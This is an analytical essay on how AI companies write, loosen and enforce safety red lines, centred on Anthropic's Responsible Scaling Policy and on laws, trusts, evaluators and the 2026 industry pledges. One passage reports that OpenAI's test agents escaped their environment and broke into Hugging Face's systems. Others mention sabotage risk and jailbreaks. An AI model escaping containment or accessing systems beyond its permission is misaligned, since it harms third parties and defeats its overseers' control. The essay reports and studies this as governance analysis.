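Narrow written conditions make an exception harder to stretch. They work best if an outsider can check afterwards whether the company met them, as with "when a court has issued a warrant for a named person" but not "in exceptional circumstances". In 2024 Anthropic wrote an exception to its usage policy that allows selected government agencies to use its Claude models to analyse foreign intelligence, but it kept its bans on designing weapons and on domestic surveillance. Naming a particular activity is useful, but Anthropic decides which agencies qualify, and outsiders have little chance of seeing what those agencies do.

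An expiry date changes what happens if nobody acts. An exception without one continues until somebody proposes to end it, whereas an exception with one ends unless somebody proposes to renew it. This may stop a temporary measure from becoming the new normal. Renewal can become a formality, though, especially if the company has already paid for the equipment. If Larkfield renews 90% of its exceptions each year, 59% will still be in force after five renewals. No leading AI company appears to put expiry dates on exceptions to its red lines. (An expiry date on the red line itself would do the opposite, since the company could get rid of the line by doing nothing.)

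A notice period gives employees, customers and officials time to object before a change takes effect. Some arms control treaties require a country to give notice before it withdraws. In May 2025 Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard about a week before it released Claude Opus 4, the first model it applied that standard to. If its policy had required ninety days' notice, the company would have had to meet the old standard or delay the release. In 2024 Anthropic promised to publish changes to the RSP before they took effect, but it set no minimum period. OpenAI has promised to explain its changes, but not to give notice of them.

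A notice period also makes a company take longer to correct a threshold it has set in the wrong place. If the period applied only to changes that weaken a line, the company could at least tighten its safeguards immediately.

The same distinction could apply to votes. Larkfield might let its chief executive tighten a threshold alone but require six of its seven directors to approve any loosening. This makes sense because commercial pressure mostly favors loosening. Anthropic and OpenAI use the same procedure for both kinds of change. A company with separate procedures would need someone to decide which kind each change was, and that can be hard. Anthropic's new definition of its automated research threshold, for example, could be a clarification, a weakening or both. Managers might also hesitate to tighten a line if they knew it would be hard to loosen again. And requiring six votes is a weak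 check if the chief executive chose the directors, which is one reason to give outside trustees a say.

Larkfield would still need a way to correct an urgent mistake. It could let the chief executive loosen a threshold immediately, but only for thirty days and with a public explanation. The old threshold would then return unless six directors had voted to confirm the change.

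## The view that fixed unilateral lines are a mistake while rivals continue

Even a good amendment procedure can't do much to fix a promise that a company should never have made. People who favour the fifth explanation think companies usually shouldn't promise to stop even if rivals continue. They expect companies to abandon such a promise under pressure, and some think the companies would be right to. Much of the argument concerns Anthropic's commitment to pause, which lasted from September 2023 until February 2026.

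### The promise of 2023

Anthropic (2023) organised the first version of its RSP around AI Safety Levels (ASLs), modelled loosely on the American biosafety levels for handling dangerous germs. Higher levels covered more dangerous models and required stronger safeguards. Anthropic's models were then at ASL-2. A model would reach ASL-3 if it substantially raised the risk of a deliberate catastrophe, on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, or if it showed early signs of being able to copy itself and keep running. If Anthropic became able to build models faster than it could develop safeguards for them, it would pause training or delay their release until the safeguards caught up.

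Anthropic's staff would test a model each time the effective computing power used to train it had grown fourfold, using tests set to give a warning before the model became dangerous. If the warning came before the next safeguards were ready, they would stop training and find out whether it was a false alarm. If the model had already passed the next level, they would lock down its weights, and senior executives would consider deleting them. The company also promised to manage its finances so it could afford a pause.

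Anthropic said it might substantially loosen the policy in an "extreme emergency", such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent and AI would help to prevent it. Ordinary competition did not qualify. Anthropic would consult governments first and make its case in public as far as it could. In a footnote about how to measure a model's danger, it wrote that other companies' models posing a risk "does not mean it is acceptable for ours to".

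Anthropic also admitted that reaching the higher levels might take "research or technical breakthroughs". It did not define ASL-4, but promised to do so before training its first ASL-3 model.

Anthropic advertised the pause anyway. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement to the British government, it said it was adopting the RSP unilaterally and called the pause commitment perhaps the policy's "most notable aspect".

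### A wider exception

In October 2024 Anthropic still described the RSP as a "public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophe without adequate safeguards. But Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary for the research organisation GovAI, that the second version of the policy had a much broader exception. This clause, which Anthropic kept in May 2025, allowed the company to lower its safeguards if another developer passed one of the policy's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protection and in a way that seriously endangered the world. Anthropic reasoned that its own models would then add little to the danger. If it lowered them, it would have to acknowledge the overall risk, including from its own models, and press the US government to act.

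This comes close to the argument that Anthropic had rejected in 2023, and every company can use it at once. Suppose five companies each add two percentage points to the chance of a disaster. Each can truthfully say that stopping alone would only lower the chance from 10% to 8%. The clause was in a footnote to a paragraph about amending the policy, so many readers probably never saw it.

Anthropic also loosened other parts of the policy. In its log of changes to the RSP, Anthropic (2026) lists several ways it fell short during the first year. For example, it finished one round of tests three days late, and in one domain it did not design its tests to provide the sixfold safety margin it had promised, because its techniques could not predict such margins with confidence. The company concluded that it needed more flexibility, so it extended the interval between tests from three months to six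 and dropped the fixed margin. In March 2025 it also withdrew its promise to define each new level in advance. Each change is easy to defend on its own, but after the last one Anthropic could reach ASL-3 without having decided what ASL-4 would require.

Anthropic kept the commitment to pause in its May 2025 text. If a model needed ASL-3 safeguards that weren't ready, the company would first try temporary measures that gave the same protection. If those failed, it would withdraw the model and not train anything equally capable until its security was good enough. It thought its required safeguards were "achievable with sufficient investment and advance planning". The governance section still provided for pause procedures and exercises, but it no longer included the promise about finances, which might have done more than any other clause to make a long pause possible.

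Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards that same month. It was not sure that its new model had crossed the threshold, but it could no longer rule that out, and its policy required it to treat such a model as if it had.

### What version 3 changed

By early 2026 Anthropic was having trouble with a different threshold, which a model would cross if it could do all the work of a junior researcher at the company. Anthropic would then have to explain how it had dealt with the risk that the model might pursue goals of its own. On 10 February Anthropic said that its latest model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not crossed the threshold, but that confidently ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and depended on more subjective judgement than it would like. It published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model anyway, as it had promised to do for models of that strength.

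Two weeks later, on 24 February, Anthropic replaced the whole policy with version 3, which dropped the threshold. That same week, it refused to give up its limits on military use.

| What Anthropic did | Commitments |
|---|---|
| Kept | ASL-3 protections against help with chemical and biological weapons; the Responsible Scaling Officer; staff reports of breaches; a yearly outside review of procedure |
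| Turned into recommendations for the whole industry | Security strong enough to stop theft by states; a strong argument that catastrophic risk is low at each threshold |
| Added | Risk Reports; a Frontier Safety Roadmap; outside review in some cases; duties to delay that depend on rivals |
| Dropped | The general promise to pause; the junior-researcher threshold; radiological and nuclear weapons as named risks |

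Anthropic now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. It covers the company's public models and any internal ones that pose significant extra risks, and explains why the company thinks the benefits justify the risks. The Roadmap lists safety goals, which Anthropic calls public goals rather than "hard commitments", and Anthropic grades its own progress towards them. If the company goes ahead largely because its own models add little to a high industry-wide risk, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the Risk Report. This keeps the reasoning of the old competitor clause but adds a check on it.

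Williams and Freund say Anthropic has changed its starting point. It used to begin with strong safeguards, which it might lower if rivals were careless. It now begins with weaker ones and will strengthen them if rivals strengthen theirs or if it has a clear lead.

An appendix sets out when Anthropic would still delay. Suppose, for example, that Larkfield has two rivals and has built a model that could dramatically speed up AI research.

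- If Larkfield has clear evidence that neither rival will soon have such a model, it has to hold back until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk, or until it no longer has a significant lead.
- If it has strong evidence that both rivals are close behind but have strong safeguards, it has to delay until its own are at least as good.
- If one rival is close behind and careless, Larkfield has no duty to delay, however careful the other one is.

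The last situation is the one that people worried about an AI race most expect. A single careless company is enough to release everyone else from the duty. Uncertainty now has a different effect as well. Under the old policy, a company that couldn't tell whether a model was dangerous had to add safeguards, whereas Larkfield has to delay only if it has good evidence about its rivals, and companies keep much of that evidence secret. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to know which situation it is in. (It also promises a significant effort to match any better safeguard that a rival has adopted at a reasonable price, but not necessarily to delay while it does so.)

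By July 2026 Anthropic had revised version 3 four times. In April it added that it "would strongly consider pausing" even where the appendix didn't require it. Later that month it gave the trust a right to approve outside reviewers. In May it rewrote its threshold for new kinds of biological and chemical weapons. Previously, a model met the threshold if it significantly helped a team of moderate means. According to Anthropic, a model now has to replace one of the few hundred specialists in the world whom such a team would otherwise need to recruit. But the required harm fell from far worse than COVID-19 to about as bad or worse.

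The threshold for automated research changed most. In February it was the point at which a model could compress two years of past AI progress into one. In April Anthropic said this meant doubling progress in what AI can do, which is much more than doubling researchers' productivity. If a normal year makes training nine times more effective, a doubled year has to make it 9 × 9 = 81 times more effective. Anthropic also added that models could reach the threshold by replacing its entire research staff at no more than about five times the price.

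The July revision made the test stricter again. Suppose AI used to improve by 10 units a year and still does, but would now improve by only 5 without AI tools. This would have met the April test for doubled progress, because the rate is twice what it would be without AI. It would not meet the July test, which also requires progress to be twice as fast as in any sustained period before AI did much of the work, or at least 20 units a year in this example.

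### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic had expected it to be clear when a model crossed a capability threshold. The company would then add safeguards, and the evidence would help persuade other companies and governments to act. Instead, it found itself in a "zone of ambiguity" (Anthropic, 2026). Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer make a strong case that they were safe, but the results didn't show that they were dangerous either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out. The results were still ambiguous, partly because such studies take so long that more powerful models are available before they end.

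Ambiguity alone does not make an if-then commitment unworkable. Anthropic faced it in May 2025 and added the ASL-3 safeguards as a precaution, at a reasonable cost. The same caution at the next level might have meant stopping work for years over a model that was perhaps harmless.

The second difficulty was the safeguards required at that next level. Anthropic quotes a report on protecting model weights from theft by RAND, an American research organisation. The report says that meeting its highest standard, which is meant to stop the most capable state hackers, is "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies. Anthropic had hoped that by this point governments would see the dangers and help with the measures no company could manage alone. Instead, it said, politicians had turned towards competitiveness and growth, and safety had gained little ground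 in the US federal government.

In the policy, Anthropic argues that the public's safety depends on what all developers do. If one paused and the others did not, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the one that paused would lose its chance to do useful safety research. The company says this has not happened yet but seems likely enough to prepare for.

Anthropic could have defined ASL-4 so loosely that it was easy to comply with, but decided against this because it would have undermined the spirit of the policy. That decision deserves some credit, since outsiders would have found a quiet redefinition much harder to notice than an open repeal.

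### Karnofsky's change of mind

Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3 according to Williams and Freund, has defended it in more personal terms. He helped METR develop the idea of responsible scaling policies in 2023 and joined Anthropic full time in January 2025. He says he began pushing for the rewrite the following month.

Karnofsky says he wanted these policies to make companies work urgently on safeguards, to try out practices that might later become law, and to build agreement about the risks. He says that getting a company to stop on its own was never a main purpose. METR's original proposal had an escape clause for a company whose rivals raced ahead, though the company would have had to tell its staff, board and government that its own work was no longer safe. Karnofsky now thinks this wording assumed much clearer evidence of danger than anyone has been able to produce. He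 accepts that many people thought Anthropic had bound itself to pause, and that the company was responsible for that impression.

Some of his views did change. In 2023 he assumed that companies would push back against demands they could not meet, and that they could work something out later if a few of those demands proved impossible. He already doubted that a company could protect its weights from a determined state if powerful AI arrived soon, but he expected people to treat the policy as a first draft. Instead, they came to treat it as nearly untouchable. He says he would have argued for a far less ambitious first version if he had foreseen this. He has also become more doubtful that anyone can write a binding promise that will still be good several years later.

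Karnofsky thinks Anthropic might one day be right to pause alone, but he can't specify the circumstances well enough to commit to it now, because they depend on the politics of the time and on who would find the evidence convincing. He thinks a company that paused today to raise the alarm would look deluded and would help its rivals raise money and hire staff. He also rejects the comparison with a prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone would prefer to stop if the others did too, because he thinks some companies close to the front would see a rival's pause as an opportunity.

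Critics can reply that a company gains little credibility from warnings that never change what it does. By pausing, it would at least give up enough to show that it meant the warnings. Karnofsky answers that governments listen more to a company that is winning, just as chess players take a draw offer more seriously when it comes from the stronger side. Nobody has tried either approach under real conditions, so the disagreement rests mostly on guesses about how officials would react.

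### The pressure not to declare a threshold

Karnofsky's most original argument is that fixed lines put pressure on the people who assess the models. Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance that a model would reach one of the higher thresholds within two years. Karnofsky saw no realistic way to have the matching safeguards ready by then without pausing, perhaps for years, or slowing down almost as much. Everyone involved therefore knew that declaring a threshold crossed could do the company enormous damage. He says he felt great pressure to conclude that models lacked the dangerous abilities, or that safeguards were on course to be strong enough. He does not think the company made any unreasonable decisions as a result.

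This could happen without anyone lying. Suppose Larkfield's testers could honestly defend any estimate between 40% and 70% for the chance that a model has crossed a threshold. They will probably report the figure they find most convincing if crossing it means a month of extra security work. But if it means closing the training programme for three years, everyone who reads the draft will have a reason to ask whether 40% is the more careful estimate.

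Karnofsky concludes that a company will describe its risks more honestly if it doesn't face a ruinous penalty for doing so. He is well placed to know about the pressure, though he works for the company that benefits from removing the penalty. His argument also supports other remedies. For example, Larkfield could keep the penalty and let someone who owns no shares in the company decide whether the model has crossed the threshold.

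Removing the penalty also makes an honest answer less useful, because under version 3 Anthropic could report that a model poses a high risk and keep using it. Some of the pressure against answering honestly remains, because crossing the automated research threshold can still trigger an outside review or a duty to delay. Anthropic has redefined that threshold twice since February.

### Ambitious goals within reach

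Karnofsky thinks a public goal works best if it is ambitious, achievable and robustly beneficial, meaning that it will still seem worth the effort after circumstances change. Anthropic had instead asked what would make the risk low and then promised to do it. He compares setting goals to running a five-kilometre race, where most people will run faster if they try to beat their own best time than if they try to break the world record.

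Karnofsky's evidence is the ASL-3 safeguards, which included filters that block dangerous requests and answers and had to withstand jailbreaks, the tricks people use to get around a model's restrictions. Many departments had to cooperate. Engineers had to build the filters into live products and keep them cheap to run, other staff had to deal with customers whose harmless requests had been blocked, and partner companies that sold the model had to run the same checks. Karnofsky believes Anthropic would not have reached this level of protection without something like the RSP, because everyone knew the company had promised it and its leaders supported it. He is less sure that it was worth all the effort.

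He calls the results in security mixed. The policy led the company to hire and build more, and to limit how much data could leave its systems at once, which slows the theft of a large file of weights. But staff disagreed about whether the standard covered skilled insiders, and he worries that the focus on weights distracted from many more mundane weaknesses. The ASL-4 goals were worse because they seemed so distant that people could either gamble on unlikely breakthroughs or make small improvements and hope the deadline was far away.

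This evidence comes from one person inside one company, and nobody knows what Anthropic would have built without the RSP. It also doesn't show which part of the policy was effective. Karnofsky credits the shared public goal, but the company had also said it would withdraw a model or stop training if it missed the ASL-3 goal. He admits that embarrassment and poor performance reviews may be a weaker incentive than that threat, and says it is an open question whether the Roadmap will work as well.

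In April 2026 Anthropic reported that it had met two of the Roadmap's goals: launching several ambitious security research projects and completing an internal report on its data retention policies. It then replaced the first goal with more detailed ones for the projects it had launched. Both steps are useful, but a company rarely has to give up much to start a project or write a report. This early progress therefore doesn't settle the question, and a better test will come when a goal conflicts with a release date.

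### Replies to version 3

Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but became more positive as they studied it. They thought Anthropic could keep its promise and fall behind, leave the promise in the policy and invoke the competitor clause when needed, or drop the promise and explain why. They preferred the third option because they had never thought the company was likely to pause and wanted it to be honest about that. They also valued the Risk Reports, especially their coverage of internal models, and noted that Anthropic had not lowered any existing safeguard.

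Their approval has limits. They think dropping the promise makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, since breaking it would have brought public scrutiny and perhaps action by regulators. They doubt that a report admitting to high risk would cause the same reaction. They also worry that other companies will copy the weaker commitments but not the new reports. If Anthropic believes only collective action can solve the problem, they think it should push harder for regulation. It could also have made more promises on its own that didn't require it to stop while rivals carried on, such as a minimum number of staff for its safety goals or a board vote before it releases very capable models.

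The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz objects in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that version 3 broke promises many people had relied on when making important decisions. This objection is separate from whether version 3 is a bad policy. Someone might have taken a job at Anthropic, or advised others to, because the company had said it would stop. That person can't get those years back, even if the new policy is better than the old one. Kydland and Prescott described the same problem with patents, where people have already acted on the promise by the time somebody has to keep it.

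Williams and Freund report similar complaints that Anthropic had let people think the pause was more binding than it was. The competitor clause is only a partial defence. Anyone who read the footnote knew that the company might lower its safeguards because of a rival, but Anthropic removed the promise without using the clause, before the situation it described had arisen.

Karnofsky would like people to judge each revision on its merits, without presuming that loosening a commitment is bad. He says it should be hard to change a good policy for a bad reason, but not hard to change policies in general. But outsiders often can't judge the merits, because the company holds most of the evidence. A presumption against loosening is a crude substitute for that evidence, but it may be the best one they have. Another critic had expected Anthropic to weaken its promises and was more disappointed that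 Karnofsky, like the company's chief executive, seemed to treat the lack of regulation as outside his responsibility.

### Competition or an impossible design

Anthropic's defenders give two explanations that are easy to confuse: that rivals made the promise harmful to keep, and that it was badly designed because no company could have built the higher safeguards in time. If competition is to blame, a similar promise might last in an industry where everyone had to stop together, but if the safeguards couldn't have been built in time, the company should have promised something else from the start.

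Neither problem was new in February 2026. Anthropic had strong rivals in 2023, and it wrote the emergency exception and the footnote about other companies' models with those rivals in mind. It also warned from the start that the higher levels might require breakthroughs. Karnofsky says that the poor prospects for regulation were already known and that the rewrite was mainly about fixing design flaws, whereas the company's announcement cited the political climate as one reason. Anthropic's experience of testing models that were neither clearly safe nor clearly dangerous was newer, and it is the best evidence that the company had learned something.

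But Anthropic could have kept its promise. It had promised to stop if the safeguards weren't ready, not to have them ready by a certain date, and any company can stop. The pause would have lasted until the safeguards were ready, and how much the company lost would have depended on its competition.

Suppose Larkfield is six months ahead of a rival that never pauses. If its safeguards are two months late, Larkfield pauses for two months and is still four months ahead. If they are three years late, it ends up two and a half years behind. If the rival has to pause too, Larkfield keeps its six-month lead in both cases. Competition therefore made the design flaw ruinous, but the competition was bearable as long as the safeguards were within reach, as they were at ASL-3.

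The best evidence of which mattered more would be internal estimates from 2023 of how long ASL-4 would take. If staff already expected it to take many years, the company made a promise it had reason to think it would not keep. Karnofsky's early doubts about protecting weights from states suggest they did, but he did not work at Anthropic then. In May 2025, three months after he says he began to push for the change, the company still publicly called its required safeguards achievable. It had not yet defined the ASL-4 safeguards, so it is unclear how much that assurance covered.

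Anthropic's behaviour with a clear lead would also help show whether it dropped its promise because of competition. If it was mainly worried about rivals, it should be willing to delay when none is close, as the appendix to version 3 requires. If it found reasons not to delay, competition would look more like an excuse. This test is weakened by the fact that Anthropic decides whether its lead is significant. Outsiders could also watch what happens if governments make every developer meet the same standard. A company that had dropped its promise only because of competition should welcome such a law, even a strict one.

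The record so far partly supports the view that only flexible commitments last. Anthropic kept its promise at ASL-3, where it could manage the safeguards, and repealed it at the higher levels, where it thought it could not. But a company that promises only what it expects to achieve will seldom have to break its word, and the public may most need protection from models that nobody can yet safeguard.

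## The view that only an outside enforcer keeps a line in place

Anthropic could repeal its promise to pause because nobody outside the company could block the change. People who hold this view expect the same to happen to any red line whose author also interprets it, runs the tests and can amend the text. A company with all three powers rarely has to break a promise, because it can decide that the promise doesn't cover a particular model, that the model passed the tests, or that the promise needs updating.

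*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) compares the problem to football, where no player calls his own fouls. It distinguishes the ability to build a model, the ability to check it and the authority to stop it. It finds that at most AI companies, outsiders can ask, warn or publish but can't stop anything.

*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* applies a test from the political scientist Mark Bovens, which requires that somebody independent can see what an organisation does, make it justify itself, and impose consequences if the justification is poor. American regulation of medical devices meets all three conditions, since the Food and Drug Administration reviews devices before sale, questions manufacturers in front of expert committees, and can withdraw a device from the market. Of the six arrangements the paper compares, AI companies' voluntary commitments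 have the weakest rating for design. The ratings are one analyst's judgement, though few people would dispute this one.

### Laws that hold a company to its own framework

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (2025), applies in full to companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ calculations and have annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must write, publish and comply with a safety framework. New York's RAISE Act follows the Californian text closely. New York's legislature first passed a version that would also have banned releasing any model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the ban was dropped in negotiations with the governor.

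The European Union's AI Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to test them, reduce the risks, secure the models and report serious incidents. The Code of Practice (2025), a voluntary guide to meeting these duties, adds a safety framework. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed the code, but Meta refused.

| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | AI Act and Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | Duties from August 2025, fines from August 2026 |
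| Must a company follow its own framework? | Yes | Yes | Yes, if it signed the code |
| May it weaken the framework? | Yes | Yes | Yes, but it must still meet the Act's duties |
| Notice of a change | New text and reasons within 30 days afterwards | As in California | New text to the EU's AI Office within five business days afterwards |
| Who can act | State attorney general | State attorney general | European Commission |
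| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

Under SB 53, a company no longer has the final say over what its promise means, because the attorney general can take a different reading to court. In February 2026, Fortune reported that a watchdog group, the Midas Project, had accused OpenAI of breaking the law. OpenAI had rated a coding model High for cybersecurity, and the group argued that OpenAI's framework then required safeguards against the model acting on its own, which OpenAI had not put in place. OpenAI replied that it needed those safeguards only for models that could also work alone for long periods, though it called its own wording ambiguous.

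The Californian law does much less to stop companies from amending their frameworks. A framework has to cover certain topics, including thresholds, safeguards, security and internal use, but the law sets no minimum standard for any of them. On a literal reading, Larkfield could raise its limit from eight weapons tests to nine on Monday, release its model on Tuesday and explain the change four weeks later, though the attorney general might argue that the old text still bound the company until it published the new one. Anthropic's repeal in February 2026 would have satisfied the rule, because the company gave its reasons with the new policy. Like publicity, the law does more to discourage secret breaches than open repeals.

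European law comes closer to setting a minimum standard. A company that signed the code may loosen its framework, but it has also agreed to go ahead with a model only if it judges the systemic risks acceptable, and the Commission can disagree. The vagueness of "acceptable" matters less here because the company's judgment isn't final. The Commission can demand documents, evaluate a model itself and, in serious cases, order a company to restrict or withdraw it. But it can't fine a company simply for departing from its framework. It would have to show that the company had breached a duty in the Act, such as the duty to reduce systemic risk.

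The fines also differ in size. For a company with revenue of $20 billion a year, California's maximum of $1 million for a single violation is about 26 minutes' revenue, while Europe's 3% is $600 million. If holding back a model for two months would cost Larkfield $300 million, the European fine would deter it whenever the chance of having to pay was above 50%. The Californian fine would not deter it even if payment were certain, so deterrence there depends on the embarrassment of a lawsuit and on how many violations a court counts.

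Neither attorney general can act on a problem that nobody reports. SB 53 therefore protects employees who work on the most serious risks if they report a grave danger or a violation to the authorities, and it requires large developers to give them an anonymous way to raise concerns inside the company. This eases the fear of dismissal but doesn't protect the shares an employee may lose by leaving.

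Private citizens can't sue under SB 53 when a company breaks its own framework, but they can sue under older laws once someone has been harmed. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that agents it was testing had escaped their test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes a class action over the break-in that relies on a California computer fraud law. Such a suit gives outsiders real power, but it concerns the damage, so OpenAI would face it even if it had never published a red line.

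### Deceptive claims

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against companies that deceive consumers. Under its long-standing test, a claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something that would affect what they buy or do. If Larkfield advertised that it tested every model for weapons risks but had skipped the last two, the FTC would have a plausible case.

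A promise about the future is harder to police. If Larkfield sincerely promised in 2024 to hold back dangerous models, then changed its mind in 2026 and announced the change, it did not lie at either point. The FTC would also need to show that customers cared about the promise, and someone who pays for help with spreadsheets probably did not choose the product because of it.

The FTC has sometimes treated a change of policy as a wrong in itself. In 2004 it brought a case against Gateway Learning, an educational publisher that had promised not to share its customers' personal information, then rewrote its privacy policy and applied the new terms to data it had already collected. The FTC called this unfair to people who had handed over their data under the old promise. This argument applies most easily to promises about customers' own data. It would be much harder to apply to a capability threshold,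 since the people who relied on Anthropic's pause were mostly employees, officials and the general public, who had not bought anything because of it.

Penalties usually come late. The FTC generally can't fine a company for a first deception of this kind, but it can impose an order and seek fines if the company breaks it. Facebook agreed in 2019 to pay $5 billion for violating an order from 2012. On that timetable, an AI company could release several generations of models between its first broken promise and its first large fine.

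The FTC's independence also matters. Its chairman is one of the officials President Donald Trump chose to lead the White House's work on AI (Ruberry, 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*). Duball notes that Trump left the FTC out when he listed the agencies that would deal with misuse of advanced models.

### Anthropic's trust

A company can also give outsiders power over its board. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk…* (Fortune, 2026) describes the ownership structure of Anthropic, which has filed to sell shares to the public. The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority of the directors, and its trustees may not directly hold Anthropic stock. The seven founders' own company holds a single share with 50.1% of the vote on almost everything else, so public shareholders will have almost no control.

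This arrangement protects the board from investors who want a faster release. A fund that buys a tenth of Anthropic can't replace the directors who voted to delay a model. The trustees are also better placed than a regulator to hear about a problem early. They have less to gain from a launch because they own no stock directly.

But the trustees' power is indirect. The board only has to consult them before it amends the RSP. They could object to an amendment by electing different directors, but that would be a drastic response to a change such as a narrower definition of automated research. No particular event obliges them to act, and the company faces no penalty if they do nothing.

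The trust's power has no end date, but Anthropic explained in *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) that large enough supermajorities of its stockholders could change the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. It included this provision because the design was experimental. If the provision survives the share sale and the founders' share counts in such a vote, no supermajority could form without them, since everyone else would hold at most 49.9%. The founders could then protect the trust from impatient investors or help those investors dismantle it. Their control ends if fewer than three of them remain in the holding company for 90 days, and the trust might then depend on the goodwill of shareholders who invested for other reasons.

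### Evaluators who can look but not stop

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to give outside evaluators permanent, employee-like access. Sam Altman of OpenAI committed his company to the same step, Rosenbacke and colleagues report. This addresses the company's monopoly on testing, because an evaluator who works inside the building can see tests that staff ran but chose not to mention, and can notice when staff routinely call failed tests "inconclusive".

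The Hugging Face break-in suggests why outside review is useful. OpenAI's engineers had seen some unauthorised traffic in May but did not understand what it meant until an audit in July. An outsider might have missed it too. Access lets outsiders ask awkward questions, but what they find still depends on their skill and how much they have to read.

Access doesn't let an evaluator stop a release. An evaluator who thinks Larkfield is about to cross its own threshold can tell the managers, and perhaps the public if the confidentiality agreement allows it. Larkfield can still release the model, and next year it can choose a more agreeable evaluator. Rosenbacke and colleagues ask whether the people checking a company are paid by it or answerable to it, and what happens when the two sides disagree. They say a stop that nobody has used or tested "is a claim, not a fact", so they also want evidence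 that a power to stop works.

They describe three levels of commitment. A company can start alone by publishing who holds each power and recording its important decisions. It can then sign a contract that gives an outsider the power to make it stop, and finally a law can make the arrangement permanent. For now they ask only for publication, because a company can do that without slowing down or waiting for its rivals.

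The contract would change Larkfield's incentives most. Larkfield might, for example, agree to forfeit $500 million if it released a model without an evaluator's signature. The evaluator would have to be someone Larkfield could not dismiss and whose fee did not depend on the decision. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI promised anything like this in September.

### The two pledges of 2026

On 29 September 2026 Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, signed a one-page Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* lists its four layers:

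- controls that monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, including any attempt to hack into other systems;
- an internal team with the authority to check that the controls work and that staff fix the problems they find;
- an independent external auditor or evaluator;
- an independent committee of the board that receives everyone's reports and makes sure the company deals with them.

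None of these is a red line, because the accord sets no level of danger at which anybody must stop. A company could have excellent controls, a diligent auditor and an attentive committee, and still release a model that all three had correctly identified as very dangerous. The accord could support a red line that a company already has by making a breach harder to hide.

The accord also has no stated penalties. Trump called it "morally binding", and its text leaves open whether to turn the steps into law later (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). The same article reports that companies were already taking some of the steps or had promised to. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg reportedly came up with the idea and circulated the draft (Stan, 2026, *'This is a start'*). Microsoft and Amazon sent people to the lunch where the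 other companies agreed on the text, but did not sign it.

The accord became more precise in December. Stan's *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (2026) reports that all six companies agreed to form an internal safety team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December. By 31 January 2027 they are to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and they "aim" to hold a board committee meeting. Anyone can check whether a company has hired an auditor by the deadline. But the auditor has no deadline to finish, and the report would go to the company's own directors. The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026) mentions that Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman, wants auditors to report to a federal agency instead.

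A White House task force, the Super Intelligence Force, oversees the accord. Stan (2026) writes in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that its leaders told companies in October that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated", yet their first official meeting did not discuss new laws or rules. They plan a system for companies to report breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. This would give officials information they now lack, but how they would use it is still unsettled. The adviser David Sacks has argued that existing law punishes negligent companies. Safety advocates answer that such laws apply only after the damage is done.

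The Dumfries House Principles followed in early December. King Charles III had invited the companies to Scotland two months earlier, and the Ditchley Foundation, a British non-profit that runs conferences, drafted the text. The signatories include Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia and Microsoft, according to LaCasse in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*. The ten principles they accepted include that humans should stay in control and that models should be "safe, honest and transparent by design". LaCasse found it unclear whether the principles bind anyone. It would be hard to show that a product launch broke a promise of prudence or human dignity, and nobody is assigned to check.

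### Whether a shared pledge can remove the competitive excuse

Even a pledge without penalties might help if companies race only because they expect their rivals to. In September the heads of several leading companies said that the pace was too fast and that none of them could slow down alone. If they meant it, each company would be willing to delay a dangerous model once it trusted the others to do the same.

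A small example shows what has to be true for this to work. The table shows what delaying a model or racing ahead is worth to Larkfield, depending on what its only rival does. The same figures apply to the rival.

| | Rival delays | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Larkfield delays | 60 | 10 |
| Larkfield races | 80 | 40 |

Both companies would be better off delaying together than racing together. But Larkfield does better by racing whether its rival delays (80 against 60) or races (40 against 10). A joint pledge doesn't change these payoffs, so both companies sign it and race. A penalty of 35 for racing would reduce Larkfield's payoffs from racing to 45 and 5, and it would then delay in either case.

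Now suppose that racing alone is worth only 50, perhaps because Larkfield's managers are frightened of their own model. Larkfield then prefers to delay if the rival does, and to race if the rival races. Writing p for the chance that the rival delays, Larkfield should delay when

60p + 10(1 − p) > 50p + 40(1 − p)

which means that p must be above 75%. Here a pledge could succeed without any penalty, provided that each company had good reason to believe the other. An auditor who could confirm that the rival had really stopped might be enough.

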